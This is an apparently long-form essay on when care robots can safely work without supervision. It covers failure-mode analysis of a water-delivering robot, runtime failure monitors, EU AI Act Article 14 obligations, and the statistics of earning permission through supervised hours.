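An alert helps only if the person who receives it knows what the robot may be doing and how to stop it. *Un robot chelner a început să spargă farfurii în mijlocul unui restaurant*, published by Mediafax, relays another outlet's report of a serving robot in a Californian restaurant that began to move erratically, breaking plates and hitting tables. An employee tried to stop it with an app, but that didn't work, and other people had to hold the robot still. A care home should know beforehand that its app can fail, and staff should have practised another way to stop the robot.

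### What an explanation contains

For each major failure mode, the operator should be able to answer six questions:

- What triggers it?
- What does it look like to someone in the room?
- Whom does it hurt, and how badly?
- How often does it happen?
- What does the robot then do by itself?
- What must the supervisor do?

An operator should be able to explain a failure more specifically than "The robot sometimes has navigation problems." A useful explanation would be that after someone moves the armchair, the robot may park between a resident and her walking frame, about once in 150 trips, without detecting that anything is wrong. She may fall if she tries to step round it, so the carer should hand her the frame before moving the robot.

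An operator can explain how a robot fails without knowing how its software works. A carer needs to know that the robot can't detect a glass door, but not how it turns camera images into a map. The manufacturer needs to know how the software works to repair the fault. An operator who can describe the software in detail still needs to know what the arm does in a power cut.

### Finding the failures of a robot that brings water

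Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm brings water to a resident who walks with a frame and has poor balance. The robot stops in front of her armchair, holds out a cup, lets go when it feels a pull, and backs away. It also backs away whenever something pushes against it, so it doesn't pin anyone.

The older way to list its failures is *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which the American military introduced in the late 1940s. The analyst goes through the robot part by part and asks how each part could fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. In the traditional version, each failure gets three scores from 1 to 10:

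*risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection*

A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice. A gripper that lets a cup slip might score 7 × 5 × 2 = 70. This happens fairly often, but everyone sees the spill. A dirty distance sensor might score 8 × 2 × 8 = 128. This failure is rarer, but nobody notices it until the robot fails to slow down, so the home should deal with it first.

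Multiplying the ratings can rank a nuisance above a failure that could kill someone. The deadly failure might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while the nuisance scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The operator should therefore examine every severe failure, whatever its score.

A bigger weakness is that the analysis starts from parts that break, and no part breaks when the resident leans on the robot to pull herself up. A careful team can add misuse to the list, but nothing in the method prompts them to.

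*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies hazard analysis to a breast-screening robot, explains that many accidents come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. The causes include software logic, bad timing, wrong assumptions and poor coordination between people and machines. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for such interactions.

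The analyst begins with the harm to prevent, here a fall, and works out who or what controls each movement. The next step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. For the command "back away", there are four possibilities:

- The robot doesn't give the command when it should, and the resident can't get out of her chair.
- It gives the command when it shouldn't, because she is leaning on it.
- It gives the command too early, while she is still gripping the cup.
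- It ends the movement too soon and stays across her path to the bathroom.

The analyst then looks for causes. In the leaning case, the software treats the steady pressure of her hand as a collision and responds as its designers intended. Finally, the analyst turns the cause into a requirement, such as that the robot must lock its wheels when it senses a steady load. Someone still has to check that the robot won't tip over with its wheels locked.

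*The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) applied STPA to a similar task, a robot handing medicine to a patient. It analyzed the handover element by element, concentrating on the patient's actions. For the water robot, that would mean asking what happens if the resident reaches too early, lets go too soon or stands up to meet the robot.

The table combines the results of both methods. Its frequencies are invented.

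| Failure mode and trigger | What someone in the room sees | Who is hurt, and how badly | How often | What the robot does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup slips because it is wet | Water on the floor | The resident or a carer may slip and break a bone | 1 in 300 trips | Stops, warns aloud and sends an alert | Keeps the resident seated and dries the floor |
| The robot parks in the wrong place after someone moves the chair | It stands between the resident and her frame | She may fall while stepping round it | 1 in 150 trips | Nothing, because its map shows no error | Hands her the frame, then moves the robot |
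| The hand doesn't release the cup because her pull is too weak | She tugs with both hands | She may lose her balance when the cup comes free | 1 in 80 trips | Holds on for 5 s, then asks her to let go | Tells her to let go and takes the cup |
| Dirt covers the distance sensor | The robot approaches without slowing | It may bruise her shin or knock her over | 1 in 5,000 trips | Stops when its bumper touches something | Presses stop, checks her for injury and takes the robot out of use |
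| Nothing breaks, but the resident leans on the robot to stand up | Her weight is on it and her feet are unsteady | She may fall and break a hip | 1 in 200 trips | Backs away, as designed | Supports her first and sits her down before touching the robot |

At six trips a day, the resident would lean on the robot about once a month. A carer across the room can't reach her before the robot rolls away, so the supervisor's action in the last row wouldn't reliably protect her. The home needs a robot that holds still under load and doesn't tip, or one with nothing to lean on. Until it has one, a carer should stand beside the resident when the robot comes.

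A robot can put someone at risk when very little goes wrong, as an incident in Macau in March 2026 shows. *'Tech needs manners'* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that an elderly woman looking at her phone was startled by a humanoid robot behind her. She had no physical injury but went to hospital as a precaution. The head of the education centre that owned the robot said it had only waited for her on a narrow pavement, following programmed instructions under remote supervision. If that is right, the robot was supervised and did what it should, but a woman with poor balance might still have fallen as she turned.

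Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) warn in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* that STPA and an older brainstorming method struggle to cover assistive tasks comprehensively, because the tasks have so many dimensions and people behave so unpredictably. Since no method finds every failure, staff also need an instruction for failures that aren't on the list, such as keeping the resident seated and the robot away from her.

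### Starting from the room

In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) developed a method that starts from the robot's surroundings, and tested it in small trials at Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The analyst surveys everything the robot might meet, including things unrelated to its task, and asks what the robot would have to do about each one and what harm could follow. In the resident's room, the survey might turn up an oxygen tube on the carpet, a cat, or a lamp that blinds the camera in the evening, all of which an analyst could easily miss by starting from the gripper or the command to back away.

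The CHIRON team used this method for a prototype robot that hangs from the ceiling, physically supports frail older adults, and helps them with physical and cognitive tasks. According to the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*, the team held workshops with care providers in hospitals and care homes, and interviewed occupational therapists. It turned their descriptions into use cases, and combined those with the survey of hazards to write functional and safety requirements.

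The team also built preliminary models that detect the stages of standing up from a chair and distinguish the patterns of two people. The stage matters because the same pull can help someone who is already rising but topple someone who has just decided to sit back down. Two people are far too few to show that the models would work for a new resident, or for a familiar one who is moving less well than usual.

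The CHIRON project later surveyed health and care staff about the training they would need. To fill in a table like the one for the water robot, an operator needs an occupational therapist's knowledge of how stroke patients tend to fall and an engineer's knowledge of what the robot will do.

### When the robot warns and the person must act

Care-O-bot is a mobile robot that reminds people to take medicine and warns them if they have left an appliance on. Menon explains in *Considering human/machine interactions*, University of York guidance for social care, that such robots should support people in doing things themselves. The robot therefore announces that the oven is on, but the person has to switch it off. If the person ignores the warning, the kitchen may catch fire even though nothing in the robot has failed.

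Menon attributes part of this risk to how the robot behaves around people. A robot that interrupts too often, comes too close or takes no notice of how people respond loses what she calls social credibility, and people start to ignore it or switch it off. She compares this with drivers who wanted to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it would help them. People may also think the robot is wrong, because they don't remember using the oven.

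Her remedy is for the robot to drop or delay alerts that aren't critical to safety, approach more slowly, or lower its volume when the person's engagement falls below a threshold. This is meant to keep the person listening to urgent alerts, such as a warning that the oven is on.

This is sensible, but which alerts are critical depends on the resident. Menon gives an offer of food or drink as an example of a routine interruption that the robot could omit. For someone who forgets to drink and has already been hospitalised for dehydration, that offer is one of the most important things the robot does. A quieter voice is also a poor choice for someone who is hard of hearing.

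The operator should list "the resident doesn't act on the warning" as a failure mode and answer the six questions about it. For a person with dementia, the robot's response usually has to include calling someone who can switch the oven off. *The case for an intervention scale to design the balance of authority* (Van Maris, Sumpter and colleagues, 2021) describes the person and the robot as collaborating like a single system, which raises the question of which has control in a given situation. An oven warning leaves all the control with the person, even when she can't exercise it.

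### What a safety case adds

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A list of failure modes doesn't show this. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions* describe an argument as a series of claims meant to establish a conclusion, and assurance as justified confidence.

For the water robot, the main claim might be that it can bring this resident water between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. with a carer on call. Smaller claims support it, and each needs its own evidence:

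| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot stays still and upright when she leans on it | Trials with a weighted dummy pushing from every side |
| A carer reaches her within a minute of an alert | Timed drills on ordinary shifts |
| Staff notice when she becomes too frail for the arrangement | A nurse's monthly review |

Writing the case out like this makes its gaps easier to see. If the home ran all its drills on weekday mornings, it has no evidence about Sunday evening, and should either run more drills or reduce the hours that the main claim covers. The case also shows when permission lapses. A new gripper may change how the robot tips, so the home has to repeat the dummy trials, but the timed drills remain valid.

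The main danger is that the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) investigated a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. It found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined the work. A care home that has already paid for a robot may be tempted to make the same assumption. It should ask somebody with no stake in the purchase, perhaps a physiotherapist from another home, to look for situations in which a resident would fall.

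### Why learned controllers are harder to explain

An engineer can predict from a drawing of a brake that its pads will wear, but a learned controller has no equivalent drawing. Its behaviour comes from training data and millions or billions of numerical settings, and nobody can tell from these that the robot will mistake a white cup on a white tablecloth for part of the table. The operator mostly finds such failures by watching the robot.

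*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that when a controller generates movements much as an image generator produces pictures, its planned actions can vary greatly from one moment to the next. A controller that has learned to pass an obstacle on either side may switch between the two and steer the robot into the obstacle.

A software update can also make the list of failures out of date. The robot may stop dropping wet cups but start holding them too close to the resident's face. The manufacturer can truthfully report that the new version completes more deliveries, even though the carer's instructions still list dropped cups and don't mention the new failure. An explanation of how a learned controller fails is therefore valid only for a particular software version.

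The operator may be able to explain enough about a failure without knowing its cause. Suppose trials show that the robot fails to grip about one clear plastic cup in fifty, and nobody knows why. If the cup always falls into a tray on the robot and the robot then calls a carer, not knowing the cause hardly matters. But if the robot sometimes jerks its arm towards the resident's face, the cause matters a great deal, because without it nobody can say when she would be safe. A carer should then stay with her unless the arm has a mechanical limit on its reach.

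### Detecting failures while the robot works

Nobody can list every failure in advance, so researchers are building monitors that look for signs of trouble during the task. The doctoral thesis describes one called Sentinel, which needs only a description of the task and recordings of successful attempts. Sentinel compares the short sequences of movements that the controller plans, because plans that keep contradicting each other suggest erratic behaviour. It also uses an AI model to judge from video whether the task is progressing, which can catch a robot that moves consistently but does the wrong thing.

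*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel and reported that its two checks together detected 18% more failures than either one alone, so each check evidently misses failures that the other finds.

Newer monitors aim to be simpler or to warn earlier. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only two signals, how much successive plans disagree and how large the planned movements are, and concludes that these are enough to anticipate failures. *ReAP* (2026) tries to predict the risk of an action instead of recognising a failure already visible on camera. For a resident with poor balance, the early warning is more useful, because by the time a monitor recognises a collision, it is too late to prevent it.

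"Failure" in this research usually means that the robot didn't complete its task. A robot that delivers water but knocks over a walking frame on the way would count as successful. Before relying on a failure monitor, an operator should ask whether its makers tested it on events that hurt people, as well as on dropped objects and missed grasps.

False alarms are the other problem. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, set the alarm threshold from successful runs alone, so that only a chosen share of future successes should trigger it. Suppose that share is 5%, the monitor catches 90% of real failures, and the water robot fails on 1 trip in 200. These figures are invented, but they show what a carer would experience over 1,000 trips:

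| | Trips | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fails | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Robot succeeds | 995 | about 50 |

There would be about eleven false alarms for every real one, and staff would soon stop hurrying to respond. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real failures. The threshold also relies on future trips resembling the recorded ones, so it may no longer work after someone rearranges the room.

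### Separate rules and event logs

A home can also limit a learned controller with rules that run in separate software. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes keep to their diet and exercise in a rehabilitation centre. The system has nine rules, each with a default action and exceptions. The paper reports that, in simulation and on a real robot, the software kept the robot to its rules and added negligible delay. The tests did not measure whether the rules reduced injuries.

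One rule covers what the robot does when a patient stops exercising. By default, it waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them to continue. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues put the physical check after the encouragement to avoid needless interruptions, so the robot might first encourage a patient who stopped because of pain. They acknowledge that the robot's main program, outside these rules, should handle severe physical problems.

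A physiotherapist could read this rule, spot the problem and ask for a different order, which she couldn't do with the settings of a learned controller. A similar rule for the water robot would be "if the resident asks for water, bring it, unless she is standing, in which case ask her to sit down and wait". The rule still depends on the robot recognising that she is standing. If the controller and the rule both get that information from the same camera and model, one mistake can make both fail. The most important limits should therefore use a separate sensor, such as a pressure pad in the chair.

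Event logs help explain the failures that still happen. A useful log records what the robot sensed, what it was about to do, what it did, and which software version it was running. Someone also has to compare the log with what people saw, because it may contain "unexpected contact, moved back 30 cm" when the carer remembers that the resident nearly fell. Staff should report such near misses so that the operator can add them to the list of known failures before anybody is hurt.

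### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes part of this criterion law for AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the manufacturer, must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". These people must also be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. A stop button that leaves someone hanging in a sling would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for a safe state.

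The article qualifies all this with "as appropriate and proportionate" and doesn't require a list of failure modes. A manufacturer could arguably comply by supplying a good manual, even if no night carer reads it. The act's separate duty to support staff knowledge of AI doesn't ensure that carers know how the robot fails either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reworded that duty in July 2026, and the new wording states that organisations need not guarantee any specific level of knowledge in any individual.

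The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, set out two conditions for AI in a product to count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require an outside conformity assessment. Working near frail people isn't enough by itself to make a robot high-risk. A manufacturer isn't exempt from the second condition just because the law lets it check its own product when it follows official standards.

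A safety component can be software meant to prevent harm, or software whose failure would endanger someone. The European Commission gives the example of a vision system that detects a person near a robot and triggers a safe stop. It also says that an AI system built for a purpose such as comfort or convenience can qualify if its failure is dangerous. The water robot's arm controller could therefore count as a safety component, while software that only suggests music would not.

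The 2026 amendments also changed which products Article 14 reaches directly:

| Kind of care robot | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A medical device that meets both conditions, such as some patient-transfer robots | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| A machine that isn't a medical device, such as a meal carrier | No, but the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
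| A home robot that falls only under the radio equipment rules | Probably not, because its manufacturer can usually assess basic safety itself | None |
| A robot intended to recognise emotions, for instance from a resident's face | Probably, for that function | 2 December 2027 |

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the change for machinery as a late and contentious amendment. The amending regulation gives the overlap between the two laws as the reason for the change and commits to a consistent level of protection. The Commission still has to write the text that will determine whether the new requirements are as clear about understanding a robot's limits.

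Some robots will be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer puts the first unit of a high-risk model on the market before the date of application, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A care home could therefore buy a patient-transfer robot in 2029 that isn't subject to Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

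### Telling recital from understanding

An operator who can't explain how the robot fails doesn't know which alerts to rely on or what to tell the staff, so this criterion can rule out unsupervised operation. It can't justify unsupervised operation alone, because being able to explain the failures doesn't make them rarer. A manager may know every row of the water robot's table, including exactly how often it drops a cup, but the robot is still dangerous if she leaves the floor wet.

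Staff can also learn the right answers without being able to use them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with slower, more expensive tests of how well people oversee a system. A reasonable test for a care robot takes an afternoon and doesn't involve a resident.

The tester sets up a situation with a weighted dummy or an empty chair, and asks a carer what the robot will do next and what she would do. Then the tester runs the situation. Some situations come from the list, such as the dummy leaning on the robot. Others are variations she hasn't seen, such as the dummy leaning on the robot's arm while it holds the cup, or a handbag hanging from the robot's side. A few are harmless, so she can't do well by pressing stop every time.

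A carer who has only memorised the list will do well on the familiar situations and badly on the variations. One who understands the robot might reason that it reacts to any push, so it will probably back away from the handbag too. "I don't know, so I'd keep her in the chair" is also a good answer. If the manufacturer's engineer can't predict what the robot will do in the variations either, more staff training won't help, and the robot shouldn't work alone in those conditions. The test should include night staff and agency workers, and the home should repeat it after software updates.

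The criterion requires the care home, as the robot's operator, to explain how the robot fails, but it doesn't require this of the resident. This answers the opposite objection, that people safely use many machines they can't explain. Few lift passengers could describe the brakes, but somebody maintains the lift, knows how it fails and has a procedure for freeing people. The criterion requires no more than the equivalent from a care home.

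Anaesthesia is a better example for the objection, because doctors used it for well over a century without knowing exactly how it makes people unconscious. They could still work safely because they knew how it goes wrong. A patient may stop breathing, their blood pressure may collapse or they may inhale vomit, and anaesthetists watch for the signs and practise the response.

The remaining objection is that a long enough safety record might make even that knowledge unnecessary. It probably does for a robot that reads out the lunch menu. But when a robot approaches people with poor balance, its record is good evidence of safety only while conditions stay the same, and an operator who can't explain the failures won't know which changes matter. After 10,000 trips without a fall, a home might raise a resident's armchair on blocks to help her get up. The robot's handle would then be just within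 her reach as she stands, and only someone who knew about the leaning would think to check.

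## When supervision can be withdrawn and when it must return

Someone usually has to watch a care robot's first few hundred trips. This supervision protects residents and produces most of the evidence for deciding whether it can stop. A home can count the hours the robot worked, the interventions, the near misses and the injuries, but all four counts need to be interpreted with some care.

A meal carrier that is switched on for eight hours may drive for only two, and only those two hours provide evidence about its driving. An hour in an empty corridor at three in the afternoon is also weak evidence of how it will drive at lunchtime. The log should therefore record trips and who was nearby, as well as hours. Near misses are recorded only if someone notices them and writes them down. Injuries can also be hard to attribute. When a carer finds a bruise on a resident with dementia the next morning,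 nobody may be able to say whether the robot caused it.

### What a good supervisor conceals

Suppose a carer watches the water robot approach a woman who has just begun to stand up, and presses stop while the robot is still a metre away. The record contains one intervention and no injury. Without the carer, the robot might have stopped by itself, the woman might have sat down again, or she might have fallen. A better supervisor steps in earlier, which leaves less evidence of what the robot would have done alone.

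A long injury-free record under continuous supervision is therefore evidence about the robot and the carer together. To learn about the robot alone, someone has to judge what would have happened each time if the carer had not intervened. The robot's log may show that its own sensor had already triggered a stop. If it doesn't, staff can put a weighted dummy in the woman's place and let the robot continue, preferably twenty times. Two people should judge each case separately, at least one of them with no stake in the purchase, and the home should count doubtful cases as dangerous.

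The result can be very different from the raw count. Suppose there were 12 interventions in 400 hours. In seven, the robot was already stopping, and in three it was only in the way. In the other two, it would probably have knocked someone over. At three hours of work a day, the robot would then endanger someone about every 67 days. The manager could not have learned this from the intervention count or the absence of injuries.

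The number of interventions also depends on who is watching. A nervous carer stops the robot more often than a bored one, so a falling intervention rate may mean that the robot has improved or that the carer has stopped looking. Planting faults can help distinguish the two. If carers catch six of ten harmless mistakes that the robot makes on purpose, and also catch three genuine ones, that suggests the robot made about five genuine mistakes. This estimate is rough, because ten is a small sample and planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, but it is still more useful than the uncorrected count.

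Before a home moves from continuous to on-call supervision, it should also check whether the robot raised an alert in each dangerous case. If the robot raised no alert in either of the two cases above, a carer down the hall would not have known to come.

### A proposal for earned permission

Levels of Earned Autonomy, a draft by the company Wybe Labs, bases a permit on such records. The company opened it for public comment in August 2026 and described it in a preprint in September as one part of a wider scheme for approving robots. The proposal is unreviewed and has no legal force, and the company concedes that no data validate its thresholds, but it is worth examining because it gives specific numbers.

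The Wybe Labs draft starts from the difference between what a robot can do and what it is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which is about software, similarly treats the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Under the draft, a permit covers one robot doing one kind of task at one site, and states how close the robot comes to people and how its software may change. In the company's example, a meal robot in a care home may change its behaviour only through numbered software releases that have passed repeat tests.

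The robot begins with provisional permission, under supervision. To earn the next level, at which it works for long periods without anyone watching, it must meet four conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that kind of task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting only those that the robot's behaviour made necessary
- at least 98% "fallback integrity", which is roughly how reliably the robot follows a set procedure when something goes wrong
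- no unresolved near miss or injury

In the fallback procedure, the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. If a problem resolves itself by luck, that counts against the robot. This is a good rule, because a dropped cup that happens to land upright is no evidence that the next one will.

A minor injury or near miss also suspends permission automatically. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it and must be reported. Nearly all care home residents are vulnerable, so even a small bruise on a resident would presumably revoke permission, while the same bruise on a visitor would only suspend it.

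However good the record is, physical assistance stays under live supervision, and evidence from an institution doesn't carry over to private homes. The draft's research support for these two limits is unreliable. The preprint cites a 2022 article by Saplacan and Tørresen on older people's perceptions of social robots, but the bibliography dblp lists nothing by them in its contents for the journal, *International Journal of Social Robotics, Volume 14*. The cited pages begin with a paper by other researchers on measuring the quality of interaction. The title is also missing from *Diana Saplacan Lindblom*, dblp's list of the first author's publications up to August 2024.

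The two researchers did publish *Robots as Welfare Technologies to Reduce Falls Amongst Older Adults* (2022), but its abstract is about robots as fall alarms in Norway and supports neither cap. The preprint also credits a review of 20 European projects on robots for elderly care to Bedaf and colleagues (2015), but the dblp page *Jim Tørresen* lists that review under Khaksar and colleagues (2025).

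The caps therefore have to be justified by their own reasoning. The first is right for lifting and for feeding someone who might choke, but too broad if it also covers holding a straw for a clear-headed person. The second is right for anything that depends on staff, since a private home may have nobody to answer an alert. But a brake that holds in a care home will also hold in an apartment, so the mechanical evidence should apply in both.

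### What 400 hours can show

At 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, the draft allows exactly one in 400 hours. Whether a robot has none, one or two in that time is partly luck. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is:

*P(none) = e^(−r × T)*

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, which is very nearly 3 ÷ *T*. For 400 hours, that is 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, three times the draft's limit. This rate is called a 95% upper bound because if the true rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would be below 5%.

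A robot that needed one intervention also meets the threshold, but its bound is higher. The chance of seeing at most one intervention is *e^(−r × T) × (1 + r × T)*, which falls to 5% when *r × T* is about 4.74.

| Interventions seen | Upper bound after 400 hours, per 100 hours | Hours needed to show a rate of 0.25 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | about 1,200 |
| 1 | 1.19 | about 1,900 |
| 2 | 1.57 | about 2,500 |

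By the same formula, a robot whose true rate is 0.5 interventions per 100 hours, twice the limit, has a 41% chance of passing by needing at most one in 400 hours. If the home allows up to two more 400-hour trials after a failure, the robot's overall chance of passing rises to 79%. The rules should therefore specify in advance which hours count.

Good robots can also fail by chance. One that runs at exactly the 0.25 limit fails the 400-hour test about 26% of the time. Requiring 1,200 hours without an intervention would catch more bad robots but fail many more good ones. To have an 80% chance of passing, a robot would need an intervention rate about one-thirteenth of the limit. A carrier that works three hours a day would also need 400 days to complete the test.

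The 98% condition has a similar problem. If a robot follows the procedure correctly in 50 out of 50 emergencies, that shows only that it does so at least 94% of the time. Showing 98% takes about 150 emergencies without a mistake, but a home can stage them by blocking the robot's path or switching off its network.

The 400-hour test is still useful for rejecting poor robots. A robot that needs help twice in 100 hours would pass only about three times in a thousand. Passing is weak evidence that a robot meets the stated rate, but how much that matters depends on why people had to intervene. A rate of 1.19 interventions per 100 hours might be tolerable if a carer only had to move a chair each time, while 0.25 would be far too high if the robot nearly knocked someone over each time.

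### Counting injuries takes much longer

Suppose an operator wants to show that a robot injures fewer than one person per 100,000 hours. This standard is modest. At one injury per 100,000 hours, a robot that works eight hours every day would injure someone about once in 34 years, but 1,000 such robots would injure about 29 people a year.

By the same arithmetic, it takes about 300,000 hours of operation without an injury. One robot working eight hours a day would need more than a century, and 100 robots would need 375 days. With one injury, the total rises to about 474,000 hours, or 593 days for the 100 robots.

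Adding up hours from 100 robots assumes that they all run the same software in similar conditions. Hours from before and after a software update in the sixth month should therefore be counted separately, as should hours spent near different groups of people. The record may contain the least evidence about the people most likely to be hurt. If only 1% of the 300,000 hours took place near people with walking frames, those 3,000 hours can only rule out injury rates above one per 1,000 hours for them, a bound 100 times weaker than the one for the whole fleet.

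If a robot's operating hours are supervised, the absence of injuries is partly due to the supervisor, but collecting the hours without supervision exposes residents to a risk the company hasn't yet measured. Operating hours alone therefore can't justify leaving a robot unsupervised where it could seriously hurt someone, at least until many robots have been in use for a long time.

### Tests, simulation and design limits

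Testers can stage a dangerous moment repeatedly instead of waiting for it to occur. The resident in the earlier example leans on the water robot about once in 200 trips. A technician with a weighted dummy can stage 300 such moments in a few days, while observing that many in normal use would take about 27 years at six trips a day.

If the robot stays upright and still all 300 times, it probably fails in at most 1% of cases. The resident leans on it about every 33 days, so she should face a failure no more than once in about nine years. This estimate is the rate at which a situation occurs, observed in the home, multiplied by the rate at which the robot fails in it, measured in the laboratory. It covers only situations that somebody thought of, and it holds only if the dummy leans on the robot roughly as the resident does.

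There is no settled method for such testing. *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) describes an IEEE guide that is nearing completion after six years and covers open challenges and recommended practices.

Simulation software can run the water robot through a million deliveries overnight, moving the chair each time, to find arrangements in which the robot blocks the walking frame. Engineers can also replay an intervention in simulation to see what the robot would have done if no one had stepped in. But simulated residents stand up the way a programmer specified, and real residents may move differently, so simulated trips shouldn't count the same as real ones in the record. Engineers should still test every failure found in simulation on the real robot.

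Limits built into the machine can be the most effective safeguard, because they can remove a hazard altogether. If an arm is too short to reach a seated person's face, no hours of operation are needed to show that it won't strike her there. Where the robot depends on a sensor, engineers can calculate the sensor's reliability from its parts and the way it checks itself. The Norwegian company Sonair announced a certified ultrasonic sensor in a press release, *Robotersicherheit wird dreidimensional* (2026). The sensor detects people in three dimensions, independently of the robot's cameras and AI. Its ratings, SIL 2 and PL d, correspond to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by running the sensor would take about three million hours without such a failure.

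That figure covers sensor faults but not mistakes in how the robot responds to the people it detects. Even when the sensor works perfectly, the robot can stop where a resident is about to step.

A contributor to The Robot Report wants to go further and replace lists of test cases with formal safety guarantees at the highest levels of autonomy. Such a guarantee is a mathematical proof, for example that the software never commands more than walking pace when the sensor reports a person within two metres. A proof is better than any number of trials for a simple rule like this one, but nobody knows how to state "never startles a resident" precisely enough to prove it.

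### Events that should bring the supervisor back

Permission to work alone rests on evidence about a particular robot in particular conditions. When the robot or the conditions change, supervision should return for whatever the change affects, which may be a single task or a single resident.

A software update can make earlier evidence out of date, but restarting the count of hours after every update isn't workable. A robot that runs eight hours a day needs 150 days to collect 1,200 hours, so with monthly updates it would never work alone. The manufacturer should state what has changed, and the home should repeat the staged tests for known failures and watch the affected tasks for a while. A security patch that leaves the movement software alone may need only a short check. If the manufacturer of a learned controller can't say which behaviours have changed, all of them need checking. The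 home should also be able to postpone an update so that it doesn't arrive in the middle of the night.

**A new site** can be another floor of the same building. The evidence about the brakes, battery and gripper still applies, but the corridor may be narrower, the residents may be frailer, and the night carer may have further to walk. Staff should repeat the takeover drills and supervise the first trips at the busiest hours, when problems will appear soonest.

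**A change in the care recipient's condition** can be sudden or gradual. An infection can leave an older person confused within a day, and a new sleeping tablet can make her unsteady at night. The nurse who records such a change should be able to put the robot back under supervision for that resident at once, without asking a manager. An improvement can matter too, because a man who has begun to walk again after a stroke now meets the robot in the corridor.

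A near miss shows that something the home thought unlikely has happened, so supervision should return until somebody can explain the cause and has tested the remedy. The Wybe Labs draft automatically suspends the robot's permission to act alone, which prevents a busy manager from letting it carry on without an investigation. This also discourages staff from reporting near misses, because they then have to spend a shift watching the robot. A home can reduce this problem by suspending permission only for the task concerned and by relieving the carer of other work while she supervises.

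A robot that depends on an on-call supervisor should bring itself to a safe state after **a lost connection**, and it must not start another task until the connection is back. The robot can't report the loss itself, so the monitoring system should alert someone in the building when it loses contact with the robot. A robot that was permitted to work with nobody on call can keep working, unless its safety relied on the network in some other way.

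In each case, the home should decide in advance who restores supervision and who may lift it. Restoring supervision should be easier than lifting it. A carer who has a bad feeling about the robot should be able to stop it working alone that evening, and the operator can check the next morning whether she was right.

### Gradual withdrawal or a single approval

The draft requires a robot to qualify for unsupervised operation in steps. Alternatively, an independent body could test the robot once and approve it for a stated use.

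Simbe, an American company, took that route with a robot that scans shelves in shops. Simbe (2026) announced that the robot had passed more than 40 safety tests and been certified under UL 3300, a standard that covers robots including service and communication robots. The tests covered stopping for people, stability on common shop floors, and the battery and charger. The announcement is the company's own publicity, but a care home could not have run such a test programme itself.

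The best argument for a single approval is that specialists can deliberately create rare and dangerous conditions that a home may not meet in years of ordinary use, and can do so before any resident is exposed to the robot. They also don't have to manage the home's staffing budget afterwards. When supervision is withdrawn gradually, the home that wants to save a carer's time also collects the evidence, decides which interventions were the robot's fault and grants the permission. The carer may stand a little further away each week without anyone ever clearly deciding that the robot is safe.

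The best argument for withdrawing supervision gradually is that a laboratory can't reproduce the particular building and people the robot will work among. Certification tests can't reveal that a resident will mistake the robot for a trolley, or that the night carer turns off her phone. If such a problem appears while someone is still supervising, that person can intervene before a resident breaks a hip. The robot's permission to act alone can also be narrowed again when a resident becomes frailer, whereas a certificate stays the same.

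Where a home has staff to supervise a robot, the order of independent tests and supervised work matters more than the choice between them. The tests should come first, so that staff do not discover a weak brake with a resident nearby. Supervised work then only needs to show how conditions in that home affect a robot that is already sound.

Withdrawing supervision gradually works poorly in private homes. If a robot works one hour a day, a relative would have to watch it for more than a year to collect even 400 hours, and a family is unlikely to replay logs or stage trials with a dummy. In practice, someone will watch closely for a week and then leave the robot unsupervised. A robot sold to families therefore has to be safe for its stated tasks on the day it arrives, through its design and independent testing. Tasks that would need months of supervised practice in that particular home should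 stay supervised.

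## Which care tasks meet the criteria today

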